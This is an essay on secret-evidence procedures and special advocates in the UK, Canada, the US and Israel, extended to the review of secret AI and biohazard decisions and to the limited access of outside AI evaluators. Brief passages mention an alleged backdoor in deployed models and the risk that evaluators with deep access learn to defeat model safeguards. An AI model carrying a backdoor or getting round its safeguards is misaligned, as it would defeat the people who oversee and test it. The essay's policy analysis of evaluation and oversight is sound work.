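A government can meet a duty to give reasons without giving the affected party enough detail to answer them. When the Pentagon listed DJI again in June 2026, it published the justification the law required. The text, which the D.C. Circuit reproduces, describes DJI as "directly affiliated" with the People's Armed Police, a Chinese paramilitary force, and adds that the company "resides in or is affiliated with" a zone for joint military and civilian industry. It does not name the zone or specify whether DJI is located there or merely connected to it. It also does not specify whether the affiliation with the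 police means a contract, a shared laboratory or something else. Without these details, DJI can deny the claims but can hardly disprove them.

In principle the European minimum rules out a gist like that. If a party can't give effective instructions, the state has not told it enough, even if the summary looks official. But the judge must apply this test without knowing what the party would have said. Someone who has read the closed file understands what a vague sentence refers to, and can easily overestimate how much others can learn from it. The American cases offer less protection, because *Ralls* does not require a summary of the classified evidence.

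How much detail a party needs also depends on the allegation. Michael's memorandum did not describe how a backdoor would work, but Anthropic could still answer the allegation because it had no access of any kind to deployed models, which ruled out every method.

The invented company could not do the same with the gist that its model "gave dangerous help with biology". The model can give too many different answers about biology for the company to show that all of them are harmless. Yet a court might well accept that gist as the essence of the board's grounds.

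The board could reply that any further detail would help someone make a weapon. A special advocate could object that at least the test date is harmless. But a judge who asks only whether the gist is legally sufficient may never require the board to separate the date from the model's answer.

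## How well do special advocates protect the excluded party?

If the invented company's case reached a closed hearing, only the special advocate could argue that the board should at least reveal the date of its test. Special advocates have often described the limits of their job in public. Martin Chamberlain, a former special advocate who is now a High Court judge, wrote in 2012 that if the state alleged his client had met a terrorist, he could not ask the client whether he had been there. "So I will never know if he had an alibi," he wrote, in a passage that UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023) quotes.

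### What the advocates reported

In 2021, 33 special advocates sent a joint submission to Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge whom the government had appointed to review the 2013 Act. Between them they had worked on every case under the Act, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). They accepted that any secret hearing is somewhat unfair, but argued that the government had made these hearings much more unfair than necessary. Ouseley went through their complaints one by one in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022).

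The advocates complained first about communication. Once an advocate has read the closed material, government lawyers check every message she wants to send to the excluded party. The government had promised to try to clear routine messages within 24 hours, but the advocates said it missed this target. They also said officials were more likely to block optimistic messages about the excluded party's chances. If so, the messages that get through make the excluded party too pessimistic about its case.

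The government also tended to disclose late. According to the advocates, its lawyers usually began by withholding a whole document and left the advocate to suggest which parts to release. By then the advocate had read the document and could no longer talk freely to the person who might explain it. The government replied that advocates were using their requests to try to get closed material disclosed, and that checking each request took time. Ouseley could not tell who was more at fault.

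The rules allow a special advocate to call witnesses in the closed session, but the advocates said this power was largely illusory. They had called experts in only one case, a claim by alleged informants in Afghanistan, which the claimants lost. Ouseley knew of no case in which any other kind of witness had testified for a claimant in a closed session.

The advocates also lacked basic support. They rely on the Special Advocates' Support Office, which is part of the Government Legal Department, which also represents ministers in court. In the Act's first five years the office was often short of lawyers, and training almost stopped. Advocates in Northern Ireland had to make appointments to read documents at remote government sites. While Parliament was debating the Act, ministers promised a searchable database of earlier closed judgments, but the database soon lapsed. The courts kept paper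 copies in a secure room in London, but no advocate, government lawyer or judge had used the room when Ouseley inspected it. An advocate could therefore easily miss a closed judgment that would have helped her.

Ouseley, who had long experience of closed hearings as a judge, found "real substance" in the advocates' complaints about support, although they had an interest in asking for more resources.

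### What Ouseley concluded

Ouseley had to review how the Act was working, not judge whether Parliament should have passed it. He thought it was working broadly as Parliament intended. He found no sign that ministers were invoking national security merely to avoid embarrassment, and he noted that the advocates had not accused them of this. He thought that without closed hearings, some sound claims would have failed and some unsound ones would have succeeded.

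Ouseley's most important criticism of the procedure itself was about settlements. No damages claim under the Act had gone to trial, because nearly all had settled. Claims tended to settle after the special advocate and the government had finished arguing over disclosure but before the government had released anything. The government's lawyers therefore knew how strong the secret evidence was when they made an offer, but the claimant's lawyers did not. The special advocate knew too, but the government routinely objected to her attending mediation, where the parties negotiate with a neutral person's help. Ouseley recommended letting her attend so that she could privately tell the government's side if it was overstating its case.

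### The government's response

Ouseley finished his report in December 2021. The government published it in November 2022 and replied on 29 May 2024 in the Ministry of Justice's *Closed material procedure* (2024). The table covers all 20 of his recommendations.

| Ouseley's recommendation | Government's response |
|---|---|
| Fuller annual reports, including the number of cleared court staff | Accepted, but without dates of disclosure |
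| Guidance on "taint checks", which look for secrets an advocate already knows from earlier cases, and records of who acted in which case | Said that guidance and records already existed, and insisted on a check for every appointment |
| Power for judges to ask for a draft secret defence before allowing a closed procedure | Accepted, in summary form |
| Power for advocates to add their own secret grounds of challenge | Accepted |
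| Advocates to attend mediation | Rejected |
| Power to add a defendant whose name stays secret | Rejected as unnecessary, because courts already had it |
| Formal recognition of two informal channels for messages to the excluded party | Accepted |
| Written witness statements and measures against delay in Northern Ireland | Rejected |
| Excluded parties to attend the open parts of early hearings | Accepted |
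| A practice direction, meaning official guidance on running these cases | Accepted |
| Exemption from the usual costs budgets | Accepted |
| No separate legal aid approval for closed procedures | Said that no such requirement existed, and clarified its guidance |
| Better premises, training and staff for advocates | Accepted in general terms, with an office planned for Belfast |
| A database summarising closed judgments, covering the whole UK | Accepted, with a second database of full judgments |
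| One judge to handle each case throughout | Said that courts already aimed for this |

The government gave three reasons for keeping advocates out of mediation. Negotiations usually concern damages and other matters that aren't secret, new rules would slow them down, and an advocate sitting in an ordinary meeting room might accidentally reveal a secret. Ouseley had taken that last risk seriously and suggested that the advocate speak only to the government's team. The first reason doesn't address his main point. Even if nobody mentions the secret evidence, the government's lawyers know what it contains when they decide how much to offer.

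### The advocates who stopped taking cases

Angus McCullough, a special advocate for more than 20 years, announced in October 2023 that he would take no new cases until the government supported the system properly. On 15 April 2024, 25 more advocates told the Attorney General that they had reached the same position. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), they included 16 King's Counsel (senior barristers) and made up most of the practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

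In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) called the government's response to Ouseley's report a profound disappointment because it rejected important recommendations and set few dates for carrying out the others. He said he would return only once the government had implemented the report.

The government has made some progress since then. Minutes of the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the court rules, show that changes based on the report took effect in September 2025. The committee was still considering the rule on secret grounds of challenge. Temple Garden Chambers' *Emilie Pottle appointed as a Special Advocate by the Attorney-General* (2025) shows that the Attorney General has also continued to recruit. But a new recruit does not replace someone with 20 years' experience, and neither development shows how many of the 25 are taking new cases again.

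### The files in the safe

In January 2026 government staff removed a special advocate's files from her safe in the middle of a case. The judge in that case, the former special advocate Chamberlain, gives a detailed account in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (2026).

Abu Faraj al-Libi, a detainee at Guantánamo Bay, says the CIA tortured him in secret prisons. He is suing the British government, alleging that MI5 and MI6 sent questions for his interrogators to ask. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, previously acted for Abu Zubaydah, another Guantánamo detainee, who settled a similar claim in July 2025.

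Toney twice asked the support office to collect secret files from the Zubaydah case, but nobody did. In November and December she used them to argue that the government should search for documents in al-Libi's case as it had in Zubaydah's. It was obvious at the hearings that she still had the files, and the government's barristers discussed the same documents without objecting. On 16 December Chamberlain ruled in her favour on how widely the government had to search.

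MI6 was by then pressing for the files. On 14 January Toney said she wanted to keep them until a hearing on 23 February and might ask the judge for permission. On 19 January an MI6 lawyer wrote that the service's trust in her "has been dented" and that it was considering reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator. The next day an MI5 lawyer suggested writing to the Attorney General, who appoints special advocates.

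At 2.08 that afternoon, a government security officer emailed Toney that staff would come for the files the same day. She replied at 2.31 that she was out, asked them to come later in the week, and refused to let them take notes that she or other advocates had written. The officer had already left and did not see her reply. Some time after three o'clock, a security officer, a member of the support office and a member of the legal team opposing al-Libi arrived at her chambers, where staff let them in. They took the Zubaydah files from her safe and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. They also took out papers from her work for a separate tribunal, but put them back when they realised what the papers were.

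The officials sealed the files in tamper-proof bags, and no lawyer on the government's side read them. On 6 February the government agreed to return everything. The head of the government's legal service apologised to Toney for "a collective failure". But the government did not confirm until 25 March, after a pointed question from Chamberlain, that it was not accusing her of any impropriety.

Chamberlain found five failings. The intelligence services and, to a lesser extent, the government's lawyers had suspected Toney of misconduct without any basis. Security staff believed they owned advocates' notes and could take them back at any time. The officials had collected the files in needless haste, in her absence and with an opposing lawyer's colleague present, and the support office should have resisted this. Nobody had thought enough about how to keep the other side from seeing her confidential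 notes and messages. Nobody had considered that her safe might contain secret papers from other cases.

Al-Libi's lawyers argued that the government wanted to gain an advantage by depriving Toney of her notes. Chamberlain declined to find an improper purpose, because MI6 had first asked for the files in August, before Toney began using them, and had genuine security reasons for not wanting papers from one case to turn up in another. He also ruled that an advocate needs permission from the court or the government to reuse closed material in another case. But he found that the sudden urgency came directly from Toney's use of the files in al-Libi's case, where she had been very effective.

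Other advocates may therefore worry about what will happen if they do the job well, even though nobody set out to punish Toney. The incident also undermines an assurance that the Supreme Court relied on in *Tariq*. Kashif Tariq's lawyers had objected that the support office was part of the government's legal department. Lord Mance answered that a strict internal barrier separated the office from the government's litigators, and that any gap in it would come to light at once. The gap in Toney's case did, but it left an empty safe, which officials could hardly have hidden.

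The government promised new rules on handling advocates' files. Its lawyers were to draft them within 21 days of the June judgment and then give advocates, courts and the intelligence services 28 days to comment. Chamberlain chose to wait for the result before deciding whether the court should do anything more. The government does not appear to have published the rules by early December 2026.

### What advocates have achieved

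Toney's success in December shows what an advocate can do when she knows where to look. Counsel's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* reports a broader High Court ruling in advocates' favour, about immigration cases heard by a specialist tribunal. The court required the government to give special advocates the material officials had used to justify the conclusions in their security assessments, not only the assessments. By the same reasoning, an advocate for the invented company should get the test records as well as the board's summary of them.

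Closed evidence has also helped a claimant win. The Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, and in 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled in its favour. Courts normally presume that officials have acted properly, and Ouseley thought it clear that only the closed material had overcome that presumption. If the government had kept the material out through public interest immunity, the campaign would probably have lost. But ministers took the decision again in 2020 and resumed granting licences, and a second challenge failed in 2023.

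The most recent success involved a lawyer whose role differs slightly from a special advocate's. The Home Secretary had refused to confirm or deny giving Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. Apple and several campaign groups brought claims in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal's own barrister, Jason Beer, argued for their interests in the sessions they could not attend (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) reports that the tribunal publicly confirmed the notice's existence on 19 November 2026. Apple and the groups had also argued in open court that its existence was already public knowledge, so it is hard to say how much Beer's arguments contributed.

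Judging special advocates by their success rate runs into the same problem. Courts reach few final judgments after closed hearings, and if the government settles its weaker cases, those judgments will come mostly from its stronger ones. A low success rate could mean that advocates are ineffective or that the government was usually right. The rate also leaves out some of their best work, such as persuading the government to release a gist that the excluded party's own lawyers then use in open court. It would help to know how often advocates get closed material released, but the British annual reports do not record this.

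### Canada's special advocates

Canada and Britain have borrowed from each other. According to the barristers' chambers QEB, Britain created special advocates in 1997 after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it in a deportation case and pointed to a Canadian procedure as fairer. Canada used a different procedure to deport foreigners it considered dangerous, in which a judge read the secret evidence without hearing from anyone on the other side. In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), the Canadian Supreme Court struck this down, partly because a judge could not make up for having no one to argue against the government. Canada's Parliament added special advocates the next year.

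The shortcomings of Britain's special advocate system were already well known. One witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that British advocates had to deal with boxes of documents alone, without even a secretary to write a letter.

In its second *Charkaoui* ruling in 2008, the Supreme Court held that the intelligence service must keep its original notes, not just summaries, and give them to the judge. This gave the new advocates much more material to test. In 2009 ministers withdrew some of their evidence against Adil Charkaoui because they did not want to disclose it, and the case against him collapsed.

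The Canadian court also loosened the restriction on talking to the excluded party. In *Canada v Harkat* (2014), it ruled against Mohamed Harkat and upheld the special advocate system, but told judges to be generous in letting advocates communicate, even after they have read the secret evidence. Judges should refuse only if the government shows a real, not merely speculative, risk of revealing a secret. A similar rule might let the invented company's advocate ask a broad set of questions about every version of the model, without revealing which version interested her.

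### Cleared counsel at Guantánamo

American courts gave detainees at Guantánamo more protection than a special advocate provides. The detainees' own lawyers could get security clearance and read much of the classified evidence at a secure office near Washington. They could not tell a client what they had read, but they could still visit him, ask him questions and take his instructions. They could also use investigators and other staff with clearance.

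This model preserves the client relationship that a special advocate lacks, since the lawyer and client decide together which arguments to pursue. The state takes a bigger risk, because a lawyer who talks to the client after reading the evidence may reveal something through her questions. She may also have to recommend a course of action without being able to explain why.

Success rates can also be a poor measure of how well lawyers with access to secret evidence protect their clients. Mark Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall University found in 2012 that detainees had won about 59% of the first 34 rulings on whether their detention was lawful. Then the D.C. Circuit told trial judges to view the government's evidence more favourably, and detainees won only one of the next 12, although their lawyers had much the same access to secrets as before.

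### Israel's reliance on the judge

In Israel, when the state detains someone without trial on security grounds, judges examine the secret evidence and question the security services about it. Neither the detainee nor his lawyer takes part, and there is no special advocate. The system is quick, and few people see the secret evidence. An active judge may also ask harder questions than a poorly supported advocate would.

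The judge has to both test the government's case and decide impartially whether it is sound. The legal scholar Shiri Krebs studied 322 such detention cases that reached Israel's Supreme Court between 2000 and 2010 and found that the court ordered no releases. She also found that judges sometimes pressed the state to shorten a detention or agree to end it, so they had more influence than the figure suggests. Even so, a detainee who reads only that the judge has seen the evidence and found it convincing cannot tell how hard the judge tested it.

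### Outside advisers to the US surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance in the United States and usually hears only from the government. Since 2015 its judges have normally had to appoint an outside adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question. In 2018 advisers argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were unlawful. The court agreed in part, an appeals court upheld its main finding in 2019, and the FBI changed the rules.

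These advisers assist the court and do not represent the person under surveillance, who usually never learns about the case. They are therefore even more removed from the excluded party than a British special advocate is. Unlike the British rules, however, the 2015 law expressly allows the court to appoint an adviser for technical expertise in any case where the judge wants one.

### What money and rules could fix

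More funding could solve many of the problems the British advocates described by paying for staff, training, offices in Belfast and a database of judgments. The advocates' pay scale had not changed between 2001 and 2023. Other problems need new rules. Parliament could move the support office out of the government's legal department, or the courts could at least bar anyone outside that office from opening an advocate's safe. Courts could also adopt the Canadian approach to communication and let advocates attend mediation.

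The remaining weakness is inherent in the role. An advocate must not reveal the secret, so there will always be some questions she cannot safely ask the person most likely to know the answer. Even a better-funded advocate would not have known whether Chamberlain's hypothetical client had an alibi. Cleared counsel have the same problem, though they can work around more of it.

### The missing expert

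The lack of experts would do the most damage in a dispute over an AI evaluation. Suppose the invented company's advocate receives the full transcript of the board's test, in which the model explains how to make a virus spread more easily. The answer looks alarming to her, but as a barrister she probably can't tell whether the method would work or whether a student could find it in a textbook. She is also unlikely to notice from the computer logs that the testers used an early version of the model or had switched off its safety controls.

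The board would have its own biologists and engineers, and a judge might defer to them as Farbey deferred to the minister in LetterOne's case. The judge would have more reason to defer if the advocate had no expert to explain why the board's scientists might be wrong.

Ouseley recorded the advocates' complaint about evidence, but none of his 20 recommendations would give them experts. The advocates had suggested that they should be able to instruct experts who do not see the closed material. Ouseley thought they could instead pass the idea to the excluded party's own lawyers. That might work for a general question, such as how often a certain kind of test gives a false alarm, but not for the transcript, because an expert who has not read the model's answer cannot say whether it is dangerous.

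Funding and rule changes could close most of this gap. The court could have a budget for experts and keep a list of biologists and AI engineers who already have clearance, so that an advocate would not have to wait months for vetting. The experts would have to be independent of both the board and the company's competitors, and they would need access to the model to repeat the test.

Even a good expert would not know the model as well as the company's engineers who built it. One of them might remember that the March version had a fault that made it ignore its safety controls. The advocate can meet the engineers to ask about such faults before she opens the file. She should bring her expert to that meeting, because both may be unable to talk freely to the engineers afterwards.

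## Can cleared experts check a hazard decision for everyone else?

An advocate with her own expert could test the board's biological reasoning, but only for one company in one lawsuit. Many disputes over dangerous technology involve no accusations and depend on a technical question, such as how much radiation an attack would release or how easily a virus spreads. Governments often settle such questions by letting a few trusted people read the secret material and report a conclusion.

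### The fuel store at Diablo Canyon

In December 2001 the Pacific Gas and Electric Company applied to keep used nuclear fuel in 140 steel and concrete casks at its Diablo Canyon power plant in California. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local non-profit, wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear sites, to study how a terrorist attack on the casks would affect the surrounding area. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions and inform the public.

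The Commission refused, arguing that an attack was too remote a possibility, that nobody could calculate the risk, that the law did not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security matters. The Ninth Circuit rejected all four arguments in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). The judges found it hard to see how attacks could be too speculative to study when the Commission was carrying out a "top to bottom" security review because of them. They accepted that the Commission might have to keep some results secret, but said this did not excuse it from doing the study or from hearing what the public could contribute.

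Three years later, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, disagreed. It held that the Commission did not have to consider a terrorist airstrike before relicensing the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, according to Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009).

At Diablo Canyon, the Commission's staff now had to do the study. They used secret intelligence to decide which attacks they considered plausible, then calculated the radiation dose for the nearest resident, about a mile and a half away. Even the worst attack would give a dose below 5 rem, the annual limit for an American nuclear worker. The staff concluded that the store would have no significant effect on the environment.

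Mothers for Peace thought the dose was suspiciously small. Its expert had described an attack that would set fire to the metal cladding around the fuel and contaminate a large area. The group inferred that the staff had left this attack out, but could not check because the list of attacks was secret, so it asked for a closed hearing in which its representatives could read the list.

The Commission turned this down too. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2008), the majority said the benefit of sharing the information did not justify the risk, even under a confidentiality order. The staff had released redacted documents and a list of their sources, and the commissioners had read the secret documents outside the hearing and were satisfied. The staff had argued that the group's suspicion was "factually unsupported", but the staff had withheld the facts the group needed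 to support it. The invented board could make the same argument against almost anything the company wrote.

Gregory Jaczko, one of the four commissioners, published a dissent that makes the commissioners' check look rather weak. He wrote that they had no process for reviewing the secret attacks together, and that he knew of no discussion of what each had found. When he asked the staff a technical question about the fire, they first told him the answer was protected information, then admitted they would need an outside contractor to work it out. Jaczko proposed a closed session in which cleared representatives of both sides would argue only about whether the staff's analysis already covered the fire.

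In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld the Commission's refusal to hold a closed hearing. No statute required one, so the choice belonged to the Commission, even if the group's lawyer and expert already had the right clearances. The judges doubted the Commission's claim that hearing arguments about other possible attacks would be impracticable, but they accepted its security argument. Nothing in the opinion indicates that they read the secret list. Only the staff's own superiors, therefore, checked the staff's choice of attacks.

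### When the whole project is secret

The Commission and the court both relied on *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1981. The Navy had built 48 ammunition stores on Oahu that could hold nuclear weapons, and would neither confirm nor deny that it kept any there. Campaigners wanted the Navy to study the risk of a nuclear accident because three air facilities were nearby. An appeals court ordered a "hypothetical" study, in which the Navy would describe the risks of storing nuclear weapons without admitting that it had any there.

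The Supreme Court reversed that order. Congress had made the publication of environmental studies subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts classified information. If the Navy planned to store nuclear weapons on Oahu, it had to consider the environmental consequences internally. But no outsider could learn whether it had such a plan, so its compliance with the law was "beyond judicial scrutiny".

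The secret at Diablo Canyon was much shallower. Everyone knew about the fuel, and the staff had published their dose estimate and the method behind it. Mothers for Peace could therefore argue that the staff's computer program was the wrong one for studying land contamination. According to Jaczko, the staff agreed that projecting it would take a different program.

The Ninth Circuit acknowledged the difference but thought the principle of *Weinberger* still applied, because the Supreme Court had not distinguished the parties to a case from the general public. This is the least convincing step in the ruling, because the campaigners in Hawaii wanted a document that anyone could read, whereas Mothers for Peace was offering to keep the information secret.

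Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed with the result in *Weinberger* but wrote separately to stress that the government must still release whatever is not classified. He pointed to military regulations that required officials, where feasible, to put the classified parts of a study in an annex so that they could publish the rest. The invented board could similarly put only the transcript in a closed annex.

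### How a challenger can get access

The Commission lets some challengers read Safeguards Information, which is unclassified but protected and includes details such as alarm layouts and guards' patrol routes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information*, a reader must normally have a "need to know" and pass an FBI criminal records check and a background check for trustworthiness.

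The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Louisiana Energy Services, LLC, dba Urenco USA; National Enrichment Facility* (2025) sets out the steps for anyone who might object to changes at a uranium enrichment plant in New Mexico:

1. Within ten days of the public notice, the objector names everyone who would read the material and explains why they need it for a specific objection. She must also show that she is competent to use it, or that an expert helping her is.
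2. Each reader supplies fingerprints and pays $369.
3. The staff have ten days to decide whether the objector is likely to have standing and needs the material.
4. Officials then carry out the background check. The whole process can take about six months from the request.
5. Approved readers may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can read the material at an approved site, or keep it themselves if their security is good enough.
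6. They have at least 25 days to file objections based on what they read.

An objector can appeal to an administrative judge if the staff decide that she doesn't need the material. Before officials reject someone as untrustworthy, they must show that person the records they relied on and allow corrections. Whoever created the information may make the first decision about need, but the presiding official settles any dispute, which usefully limits the originator's control.

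These rules would help the biosecurity specialist who could not get into court without the facts in the board's closed file. She would only have to show that she was likely to establish standing, and could then read the file before writing her objections. She could also choose her own expert and discuss the material with them if both had approval.

But according to the order, broad requests will probably fail, so a challenger must already know fairly well what she is looking for. The procedure also does not cover classified information, and access to that remains largely at the Commission's discretion.

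Time could also become a problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, proposed in early 2026, would shorten its hearings. The Commission wants to decide applications within 12 to 18 months, according to its *NRC Proposes Significantly Restructured Hearing Timeline to Minimize Delays*. If access still took six months, it would use up a third to half of that time.

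### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier, who led the work in Rotterdam, sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led it in Wisconsin, sent his to *Nature*.

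The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that had funded both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the papers. The board was made up mainly of outside scientists and other experts. In December 2011 it unanimously advised the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The next month, its members explained their reasons in both journals without revealing those details. The advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back.

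At the end of March 2012 the board met again, read revised versions and reversed itself. It voted 18 to 0 for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's.

Several things had changed. Fouchier had explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it, though early press reports had made it sound more frightening. Both scientists spoke to the board in person. The members also received a classified briefing and heard that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds. Redaction had proved difficult because the government had found no practical way to give the missing details to the scientists who needed them. The government had also just announced a new policy for overseeing such research.

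The reversal took about three months, far less than LetterOne's lawsuit, and it shows how much reviewers can learn from the people who did the work. But Fouchier and Kawaoka could answer the board because the secret results were their own, and they knew exactly which ones worried it. The invented company can't answer in the same way because it doesn't know which information caused the concern.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH in April that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting in a way that favoured publication. NIH rejected the charge. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because much of the meeting was closed and NIH had both paid for the research and provided the board's staff.

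The vote on Fouchier's paper also shows the risk of relying on a single reviewer. Eighteen qualified people read the same pages, heard the same briefing and split two to one. They disagreed partly about how much risk is worth taking for better science, which expertise in virology cannot settle. A government that consulted only one of them could have got either answer and taken it as the expert view.

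### What AI evaluators can see

AI companies often invite outside organisations to test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities before release. These evaluators usually see much less than the flu board did. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators can often only send the model prompts and read its answers, with little technical information and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also calls for "appropriate" access to the model, without defining it.

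To fill the gap, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the company's own tests | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read answers | Brief assurances about the results | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internal signals and retrain the model on chosen data | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | A significant jump in capability |
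| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal workings, with freer retraining | Full reports and transcripts | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

Deeper access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a danger. When a model declines to explain how to alter a virus, it may be unable to, or its safety training may be preventing it. An evaluator who can only send prompts will struggle to tell which, although access to a version of the model without that training would help. More time and information also reduce false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a test and find out what went wrong.

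The invented company's release depends on a test, so a reviewer of the board's decision should have AL3 access. But these levels describe what a developer shares, and the board's mistake may be in its own records, so the reviewer would need both the model from the company and the full test record from the board. With only the model, she might fail to reproduce the dangerous answer and not know that the testers had used a different version.

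Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with this much access could learn how to defeat a model's safeguards, use an unprotected version for an attack, or carry one company's know-how to another. They suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, issuing temporary accounts, recording what evaluators do and letting them read documents only on site, and they think such measures can probably contain the risks. But most of these measures come from other industries, and leaking a bank's secrets does less harm than leaking a method for spreading a virus.

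Evaluators also can't always publish what they find. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026).

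Because METR was candid, readers can at least decide how far to trust the report. Every evaluator could disclose what access it had, what it asked for and did not get, and who could change its text, because this information would not help anyone build a weapon.

### How independent are the reviewers?

Few people can judge a flu experiment or the inner workings of an advanced AI model, and many of them work in the field they would be reviewing. A virologist on the flu board might reasonably fear that her own papers would be redacted too. An AI evaluator may have worked for the developer, or hope to work there. Barring everyone with such ties could leave a panel that doesn't understand the evidence, so publishing the ties and including members from neighbouring fields is probably better.

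Regular rotation can keep reviewers from growing too close to the people they review, but it also exposes more people to the secret and gives power to whoever controls the appointments. In July 2014 NIH ended the service of eleven of the flu board's original members at once. NIH described this as normal turnover, and many of them had served for nine years. But an agency that can replace half of its reviewers at once has considerable influence over the rest. Staggered fixed terms would reduce that influence.

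Dependence on continued access is harder to deal with. A company can put pressure on an evaluator without threatening it, because both know that the company might not invite the evaluator to test its next model after a harsh report. The UN Ombudsperson, who reviews terrorism sanctions, also relies on states that choose whether to share their evidence.

Secure funding removes some of this pressure. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposed as assessors would not need the developers' money. But MIT Lincoln Laboratory depends on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so the laboratory might find it easier to criticise a company's model than the NSA's verdict on one.

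Money can't guarantee evaluators access either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports safe harbours that would protect outside evaluators from legal consequences for their testing. These would help people who study models already on sale. Studying an unreleased model, or the government's file on it, would require a legal right of access that neither a company nor an agency could withdraw after a bad review.

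Even when a reviewer is well funded and has full access, the public still faces Sagar's problem, which is that nobody outside can check the reviewer's work. Published dissents help with this more than general assurances do. Jaczko told the public that the staff could not answer a question about the fire, without describing any secret attack. Scientists could see from the 12-to-6 vote that Fouchier's paper was a close case. A lone reviewer has no colleagues who could dissent, though, and a panel that never reports a dissent may simply have had easy cases.

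Challengers would have more reason to trust a reviewer they had helped to choose. Under the nuclear rules, the objector already names the expert, and the government decides only whether that person needs the material and can keep a secret. In the invented case, the company could nominate a biologist and an AI engineer. Its staff could brief them on what mistakes to look for in the board's file, and the two experts could then question the testers directly.

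The board might object that experts chosen by the company would be bound to take its side. Those experts might well favour the company, just as the board's own scientists may lean towards defending their test. A panel could include one expert from each side and a third whom both accept.

That arrangement would still miss cases where the board underestimated a model's danger, because neither the company nor its experts would have any reason to point them out. If the board approves a model after a secret test, someone like the biosecurity specialist would also have to be able to nominate a reader.

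## What happens when the secret belongs to another state?

The company's experts could question the board's testers only if the board were free to disclose its file. Suppose an allied government ran the test and gave the board the result on condition that nobody else saw it. The board would still make the decision, but it would need the ally's permission to show anyone the reasons.

Under originator control, a state that receives a secret report must ask the supplier before passing it to another agency, a court or the person it concerns. The supplier can agree, offer a vaguer version or refuse without giving a reason. States keep to this rule because they expect to receive less intelligence if they break it. Obama's classification order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of a foreign government's information damages American national security.

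Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, said interrogators had tortured him after his arrest in Pakistan in 2002. American officials had told British intelligence how they were treating him, and British judges summarised this information in seven paragraphs of a judgment. The Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, objected that the United States might share less intelligence if the court published them. The Court of Appeal published them anyway in February 2010, largely because an American judge had already made similar findings public. Parliament responded with the Justice and Security Act 2013, which stops courts from ordering the disclosure of intelligence to people who want it for another case.

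Originator control can also prevent the recipient from checking whether a report is true. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Germany passed on his reports but did not let American intelligence officers question him, and the United States used his claims to argue for the 2003 invasion. He admitted in 2011 that he had made them up.

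An international body is often in an even weaker position, because it usually has no intelligence service of its own and the states that supply its evidence may also vote on its decisions.

### Sanctions without evidence

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with al-Qaeda. The United States had accused him of financing terrorism. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so through a regulation. Nobody showed Kadi the evidence, and the EU institutions had not seen it either.

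A lower EU court thought it had almost no power to intervene, because the regulation only carried out what the Security Council had decided. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in 2008. It could not review the Security Council's decision, but it could review the EU's own regulation, which had to respect fundamental rights. The EU did not have to warn Kadi before freezing his money, since he might have moved it, but afterwards it had to tell him the grounds and let him respond.

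The court gave the EU three months to put this right. The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi and read his comments. It kept him on the list, and he sued again.

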